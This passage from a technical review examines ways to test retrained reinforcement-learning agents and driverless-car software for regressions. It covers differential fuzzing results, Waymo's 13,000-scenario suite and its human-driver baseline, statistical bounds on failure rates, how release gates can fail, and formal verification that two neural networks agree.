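R is the total reward for the episode, and δ is a threshold that He and colleagues set to 0 in all their experiments. Delta continues more often from starting states that lead to unfamiliar situations, a large reward gap, or different paths for the two agents. He and colleagues ran each phase for two hours, five times in each of five standard simulated tasks. They tried three training methods for the challenger, and the best was BCQ, which keeps the challenger close to actions that appear in the recordings. The table gives the results for BCQ, averaged over the five runs. Issues count as distinct if they fall in different cells of a grid laid over the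 starting states.

| Task | Agent's mean reward | Challenger's mean reward | Issues | Distinct issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

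On average, Delta found about 2,518 issues per task, 50.2 percent more than the other testing tools found with the same challenger. When Delta chose starting states without using the reward gap, it found fewer issues in every task, with a drop of 59 percent in Acrobot.

The number of issues depends heavily on how each task gives out reward. Delta reported the most issues in Acrobot, although the challenger did slightly worse than the agent there on average, within the margin of error. The agent loses one point per step until the pendulum reaches its target, so with δ at 0, a challenger that gets there a single step sooner counts as an issue. Two equally good agents would produce thousands of these. In CartPole, an episode lasts at most 500 steps and a good agent earns the maximum, so a gap means the agent failed while the challenger kept going. Those 106 issues come closest to new-only failures.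 He and colleagues grouped the agent's paths in the 3,752 MountainCar issues and found three or four patterns of behaviour.

Anyone who reuses the method should check the scale of the rewards. The printed formula for choosing starting states uses the exponential of the reward gap. A gap of 100 points, about 3 percent of the usual score in Hopper, becomes a 44-digit number, which would make the terms for novelty and for different paths negligible unless the program rescales it.

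Delta's basic criterion assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic. For random environments, He and colleagues run each agent five times from every starting state and report an issue only if a statistical test finds the challenger's rewards higher at the 5 percent level. In a version of Hopper with random wind, this left 88 issues, compared with 1,739 without wind. Each starting state now needed ten episodes instead of two, which would explain only a fivefold drop, and the actual drop was about twentyfold. Many small reward gaps probably don't persist across repeated runs. Some of the 88 may also be due to chance, since with five runs each, the test would report an issue in nearly 5 percent of starting states even if the two agents were equally good.

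Delta searches for suboptimal behaviour, but even an agent that is far from optimal can be safe. The challenger relies only on what the safety phase recorded, so it is a weak baseline wherever that phase explored little. To look for safety regressions, a tester could replace the challenger with the previous version of the agent, compare failures instead of rewards, and let an adversary disturb the whole episode, since Delta varies only the start of the episode.

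He and colleagues also retrained their agents, which gives a rare measurement of what retraining does to failures. They trained each agent further on the episodes in which the challenger had done better. The average reward rose in all five tasks. They then replayed the starting states that had made the original agent fail, and ran a new CureFuzz search against the retrained agent:

| Task | Failures of the original agent | Still failing after retraining | Failures in a new search |
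|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 167 | 0 | 37 |
| Acrobot | 1,184 | 118 | 265 |
| Hopper | 154 | 40 | 106 |
| Walker2D | 252 | 6 | 105 |

In MountainCar, the retrained agent passed every known case, but the new search still found 37 failures. A search with the same time limit found fewer failures in every task after retraining, so the retrained agents were safer overall. But He and colleagues don't report running the original agents from the newly found starting states, so the 105 failures in Walker2D could be old weaknesses that the first search missed or regressions from retraining. In the deterministic tasks, running the original agent once from each of these states would show which failures are regressions.

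### Putting every agent in the same danger

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to generate safety tests that don't depend on any agent. In the video game Super Mario Bros., a search program tries actions until it gets through a level, backing up whenever the character dies. The places on the successful path where it had to back up are dangerous but survivable, since the path continues past them to the end of the level. Each test brings the agent to one of these places and lets it play for 40 steps, repeating this 10 times to measure how often it fails.

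All agents face the same dangers, so their failure rates can be compared. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10 percent of the time, while one with the largest set of actions failed about 38 percent of the time. Among agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest also earned the least reward. Across all agents at four stages of training, the correlation between reward and failure frequency was −0.7. Higher reward usually went with fewer failures, but a tester can't rely on that for any particular update.

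This comes close to what a tester of two versions needs, and it solves the problem of a weak baseline, since the successful path replaces the old policy as evidence that a situation was survivable. However, Tappler and colleagues compare stages of training by their averages, and a lower average can hide places where the later agent does worse. Comparing failure rates place by place would reveal them. The tests also come from a single path through the level, so they miss dangers elsewhere. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024) extends differential testing of agents to environments with continuous, random motion by learning a simplified model of the environment.

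Ten repetitions are also few for a comparison between versions. Tappler and colleagues give a formula for how many runs it takes to see an event of probability p at least once with confidence c:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

If retraining introduces a failure that occurs in 10 percent of runs, a test needs 22 runs to have a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 10 runs, the chance is only 65 percent.

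## Fixed test suites and the release decision

A search aimed at each new policy can find unknown failures, but it produces a different set of encounters every time. If it finds 12 new-only failures in one release and 20 in the next, the later release may be worse, or the search may have found a larger share of its failures. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason for testing driverless cars on a fixed set of scenarios, so that releases can be compared. A fixed set contains only dangers that someone has already met or imagined, so Waymo uses other methods to find unknown ones.

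### Waymo's 13,000 scenarios

In 2022 Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios to help decide whether its software was ready to carry passengers without a driver in San Francisco and Phoenix. In each scenario another road user creates the danger, for instance by running a red light, and the car has to brake or swerve. Engineers ran every scenario in simulation, and built many of them from sensor recordings made on a test track. They also repeated about 70 on the track with soft mannequins, to check that the simulator didn't undercount collisions.

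The baseline, called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict), is a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. Its response time comes from data on real drivers. Waymo tests it braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. A real driver would have to choose one, so the baseline is better than a human in this respect. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In every group, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on the number of collisions and on the number likely to cause serious injury. It met both criteria.

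Waymo chose scenarios that separate good driving from mediocre driving. It varied the model's response time and added scenarios to any group in which quicker and slower versions did about equally well. It saw little use in adding scenarios that the model passes easily or can't pass at all. This selection suits a comparison with a human driver, but a retrained network can also fail in situations that any attentive driver would handle, and the suite has few of those. Waymo looks for such failures in other ways, including running new software on recorded driving.

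The simulator can give slightly different results each time because the order in which the car's software modules exchange messages varies. Waymo ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software. In 95 percent of comparisons, a group's collision score changed by at most 1.5 percent of the group's scenario count, and its serious injury score by at most 0.6 percent. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so two releases can differ by five collisions in a group even if the driving hasn't changed.

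### A release with more collisions

When Waymo compared one release with its predecessor, the new one had more simulated collisions in one group of scenarios, where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The old release braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Measured against NIEON, the increase was only one collision, because the car's new behaviour also changed the time at which the NIEON model began to react. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the release still met the criteria.

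Earlier braking can cause a collision. Suppose a car travels at 30 feet per second and is 40 feet from the path of a pedestrian who will get there in 2 seconds. If the car is 16 feet long and keeps its speed, it clears the path with about an eighth of a second to spare. If it brakes at 10 feet per second squared, it reaches the path just as the pedestrian does, still moving at 10 feet per second. By the definitions used for ACAS X, this is a new-only failure. But if the pedestrian gets there after 1.4 seconds instead, the car hits them either way, and braking reduces its speed at impact from 30 to 10 feet per second.

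Waymo's decision was therefore reasonable, but it rested on a judgment made after the result was known, and developers can describe many regressions as caution. A tester can check this explanation by shifting the pedestrian's timing in small steps and comparing how often and how fast each release hits the pedestrian. If a new release also changes what the reference driver does, part of the difference between the two scores comes from the baseline, so testers should also report the direct comparison with the old release.

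### Human drivers as the baseline

The two baselines correspond to two principles for accepting a new vehicle, both described in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). Under "positive risk balance", the vehicle must cause less harm than a human driver. Under a French principle, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good overall as existing or previous ones. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the UN and EU regulations on automated driving it examined, UN Regulation 157 and (EU) 2022/1426, use human performance as the baseline.

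A release can pass the comparison with a model human driver and still be worse than the previous release. If the old release avoids a crash that the new release and the model driver both have, the comparison misses the regression. The advantage of the human baseline is that it doesn't get worse when the developer's releases do. Waymo doesn't decide on this comparison alone. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes approval as an assessment of the risk that remains with each new deployment, and Waymo (2025) lists twelve criteria for it.

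*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested Waymo's software and NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes. Across 16 conflicts, the software removed 93 percent of the serious injury risk and NIEON removed 84 percent. NIEON is therefore a demanding benchmark for how a car responds once a conflict has begun, though 16 conflicts is a small sample.

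A crash in January 2026 shows what the model leaves out. A Waymo car with no one on board hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that the company's model estimates a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

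If both brake at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, the car needs about 11 feet to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour, while the model driver covers only 4 feet slowing from 17 to 14. The car therefore started braking about 7 feet earlier, which corresponds to reacting about a quarter of a second sooner. A lower starting speed would have mattered more. At 12 miles per hour, a driver with the model's response time would have stopped before reaching the child, as long as that response time is more than about 0.3 seconds, which is very quick for a human.

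It is reasonable to ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, noted in its opening file that the crash happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, places the crash in a school zone with a 25-mile-per-hour limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. The investigators had not determined a cause when they published the account in March 2026.

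Waymo's newer reference model, ReD, is meant to cover anticipation as well. Waymo (2026) writes that it can show how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict, and that it could run automatically on thousands of scenarios. ReD is based on the research in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). The simulated driver in that paper simulates many ways the other vehicle might move and at first favours those that obey the rules of the road. When events don't match its plan, it accumulates "surprise", and once the total passes a threshold, it makes a new plan, which may be to brake, steer or do both.

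Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three situations: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, and a car from the right pulls out without yielding. They tuned the model by hand on the first two and kept the same settings for the third. None of the situations involves a pedestrian, and the researchers programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each, so the model is far from a validated baseline for a child running out near a school.

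### From one failure to a family of tests

After a search finds a failure and a tester confirms it with a rerun, as in the procedure for retrained policies, the tester can add the encounter to the fixed suite for every later release. Waymo does something similar with its road tests. Its engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions, which showed what might have happened if a test driver hadn't taken over. The suite didn't cover 106 of them, so the engineers added scenarios for these. Of the 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers hadn't foreseen.

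A suite that only grows eventually takes too long to run. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems*, shortened driving recordings by listing what is in the scene in each frame, then cutting long stretches with the same list and dropping repeats. This removed more than 34 percent of the material, but the rest still revealed 99 percent of the planted faults that the full recordings revealed. Because the faults were artificial, the figure may be lower for subtle changes in a retrained network.

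Adding a found failure exactly as the search left it makes a weak test. The search timed the other car's manoeuvre against one particular policy, so a new release that drives half a second behind its predecessor may avoid the crash without having fixed the fault. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, turn one failure into a family of variants:

1. A language model studies the recorded failure and describes its cause: who was involved, how they got in each other's way, and what has to stay the same for the failure to recur.
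2. It proposes variations in the other road users, the route, the puddles or the weather.
3. Ordinary code converts the proposals into simulator files and rejects impossible ones, such as a car placed off the road.
4. The simulator runs each variant, and a person judges whether it failed for the original reason.

The last step matters because a variant can fail for a reason unrelated to the original failure. In one case, the original failure was a collision with a road user on the car's route, but a language model given only the failure type and a scene summary produced a variant in which the car ran a red light.

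Cao and colleagues tested the method on 30 failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, with six language models. For comparison, the same models also wrote variants without the description of the cause. Each method produced 180 variants:

| | Same cause | Partly the same | Different or no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the description of the cause | 65 | 34 | 81 |
| Without it | 53 | 27 | 100 |

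The difference in variants with the same cause could be due to chance (p = 0.104). If partial matches count too, the totals are 99 and 80 (p = 0.011). Both p-values overstate the evidence because they assume the 180 pairs are independent. Six pairs come from each original failure, and some failures are much easier to reproduce than others. With the description, 62.5 percent of variants kept the cause when the original failure broke one rule, compared with 5.6 percent when it broke three.

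Even with the better method, only about a third of variants clearly test the original fault, so a person has to sort them before they enter the suite. The sorted variants are much more informative than a single test. Suppose 8 of 10 variants fail before an update. If only 1 fails afterwards, the update has probably fixed the cause. If 7 still fail and only the original encounter now passes, the update has merely changed the timing.

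### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a tester runs the old and new policies in 10,000 random encounters with matched random numbers and finds 15 new-only and 25 old-only failures. The encounters in which both succeed or both fail carry no information about which policy is better. If the policies were equally good, each of the other 40 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like 40 tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 25 is

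p = 2 × [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, 15)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.15

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k encounters out of 40. This is the exact McNemar test, which Cao and colleagues also used. A p-value of 0.15 is weak evidence that the new policy is better. If the same proportions held, the tester would need about 18,000 pairs to bring it below 0.05.

The test only checks whether the two kinds of failure are equally common. A new policy with 15 new-only and 60 old-only failures would pass it easily, despite failing in 15 cases that the old policy handled. Some of those 15 may be flukes, so the tester should rerun them and judge each failure that recurs individually, like the fast climb in the ACAS X case.

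When a test finds no new-only failures (encounters where the new system fails and the old one succeeds), what we can conclude depends on where the encounters came from. If a fraction r of random encounters are new-only failures, the chance of seeing none in n independent encounters is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, that chance is 5 percent when r is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If the rate were higher, the test would have had more than a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

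| What the tester ran | New-only failures found | Upper limit on their rate, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent random encounters | 0 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 independent random encounters | 15 | 23 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 random encounters, ten runs each | 0 | 30 in 10,000, for failures that happen on every run |
| 13,000 hand-picked scenarios | 0 | None |
| 10,000 attempts by a search program | 0 | None |

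A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. The program may spend thousands of attempts near a promising encounter and never try the region where the failures are. Finding nothing is still mildly reassuring if the same program, with the same number of attempts, has found failures in earlier releases or faults that the tester planted. Hand-picked scenarios have a similar problem. Kusano and colleagues don't weight theirs by how often each occurs in traffic or use them to estimate a crash rate.

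Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million random runs, and the bound holds only for the distribution the encounters came from.

### How a release gate goes wrong

Developers often turn these comparisons into a gate, a rule that automatically blocks any release that performs too poorly. A gate that looks strict can still let regressions through.

One common cause is training on the suite. A policy can then pass every known failure and still have others, like the retrained MountainCar agent of He and colleagues. Developers can keep part of the suite out of training, but they should keep all variants of a failure on the same side of the split. The variants share a cause, so training on nine of them will probably fix the tenth. Choosing a release by its score on the suite has a similar effect, even if no candidate was trained on it. If developers train 20 unsafe candidates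 and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes.

Comparing each release only with the previous one lets small losses add up. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that tests successive versions of a text classifier on altered inputs, such as sentences with extra spaces. It blocks a version if the pass rate falls by more than a set threshold from that of the last accepted version. With a threshold of one percentage point, ten successive releases could each lose 0.9 points and still be accepted, for a total loss of 9 points.

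Individual failures disappear even faster. Suppose release 1 survives an encounter, release 2 crashes in it, and the team waives this new-only failure. If release 3 also crashes there, a differential test against release 2 won't count the failure, because both releases fail.

Testers can prevent this by also comparing every release with a fixed old one, or by treating an encounter as survivable if any earlier release survived it. The second method requires reruns, because the more earlier releases there are, the more likely it is that one survived by luck. If ten earlier releases each had a 10 percent chance of surviving an encounter by luck, the chance that at least one did is about 65 percent.

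Alteron compares the two versions only on examples that both classify correctly before the input is changed, so a general gain in accuracy can't hide a loss of stability. In one retraining, accuracy on the original sentences rose from 0.46 to 0.73, so a release check based on accuracy would have approved the new version. But among the 7,513 sentences that both versions classified correctly, the share still classified correctly after extra spaces were added fell from 0.69 to 0.45.

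Totals can also hide swaps, in which some tests get better and others get worse. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* gives another example besides the padding fix described earlier. It ran each of 506 video tests under four settings and took the majority result. Changing how the test code divides a video into windows, with the same model, raised accuracy from 48.5 to 51.1 percent, while 114 tests got worse and 100 got better.

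The number of tests with a correct majority fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy still rose because it excludes ties, and the number of tests with a clear majority fell from 470 to 442. Counting only changes in the majority result would have missed 43 of the 114 regressions, such as a test that went from four correct settings to three. A release gate should therefore keep the denominator fixed, list every test whose result changed, and rerun the old release whenever the test code or the simulator changes.

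Waymo's 35 groups prevent gains with cars from hiding losses with pedestrians, but within a group, gains in some scenarios can still hide losses in others. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating the reference model in every scenario isn't practical. Zero tolerance would also fail when simulator results vary from run to run, because even an unchanged release would have some new failures. A better rule is to require an explanation for each confirmed failure that only the new system has, and to block the release only for those that are serious or that nobody can explain.

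### Proving that two networks agree

Some tools can prove, without sampling, that two neural networks give nearly the same output for every input in some region. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced the idea of analysing both networks together to do this.

Take a single neuron that multiplies its input by 1.00 in the old network and 1.01 in the new one, for inputs between −10 and 10. Analysed separately, the old output lies between −10 and 10 and the new one between −10.1 and 10.1, so all a tool can conclude is that they differ by at most 20.1. Analysed together, the difference is 0.01 times the input, which is never more than 0.1. The same calculation works layer by layer:

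new difference = W_old × (difference so far) + (W_old − W_new) × (values in the new network)

W_old and W_new are the layer's weights. Between layers, each neuron replaces negative values with zero. If the tool can't determine whether a value is negative, it has to use a looser bound. When the final bound is too loose, the tool splits the input region in half and tries again. According to the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a successor called NeuroDiff uses tighter bounds, and DiffRNN extends the method to recurrent networks, which have a memory.

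*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several properties that such a tool might prove. Under ε-equivalence, the two networks' outputs never differ by ε or more. Under Top-1 equivalence, both networks always give their highest score to the same option. Networks can be ε-equivalent for a small ε and still choose differently. If the old network scores "brake" at 0.51 and "continue" at 0.49, and the new one reverses these scores, each score has moved by only 0.02, but the old network chooses to brake and the new one chooses to continue.

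Both properties are coNP-complete, so the time known methods need to decide them can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Earlier tools gave guarantees only for small regions, such as slight variations of particular inputs. Top-1 equivalence is usually false across large regions anyway, because altering a network changes some of its choices. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the new network to agree only where the old one is confident, say at least 90 percent sure. Their tool can prove this property for larger regions, but the property doesn't cover close calls, where a retrained policy is most likely to choose differently.

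Even a perfect proof of ε-equivalence covers only one decision at a time, with both networks receiving the same input. In a drive, a slightly different action puts the car in a slightly different place, and from then on the networks receive different inputs. Suppose the difference in actions shifts the car by at most s in each step, and the car, the policy and the surrounding traffic together multiply any existing gap by at most L per step. After n steps the gap is at most

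s × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

With s at 0.1 inch, L at 1.1 and 50 steps, the bound on the gap is nearly 10 feet. If L were exactly 1, the bound would be 5 inches. The proof about the networks doesn't give a value for L, and in traffic there may be no useful one, since a few inches may determine whether another driver pulls out or waits.

A new policy that matches the old one exactly also isn't necessarily safe, because it will crash wherever the old one did. A retrained policy is supposed to behave differently in at least some situations, so formal comparison suits changes that should have no effect on behavior, such as compressing an approved network to run on the car's computer. If the tool proves that the compressed network makes the same choices as the original in the regions that matter, testers can concentrate their simulations on the rest. The proof doesn't cover the code that prepares the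 network's inputs, so testers still have to run that code with both networks.
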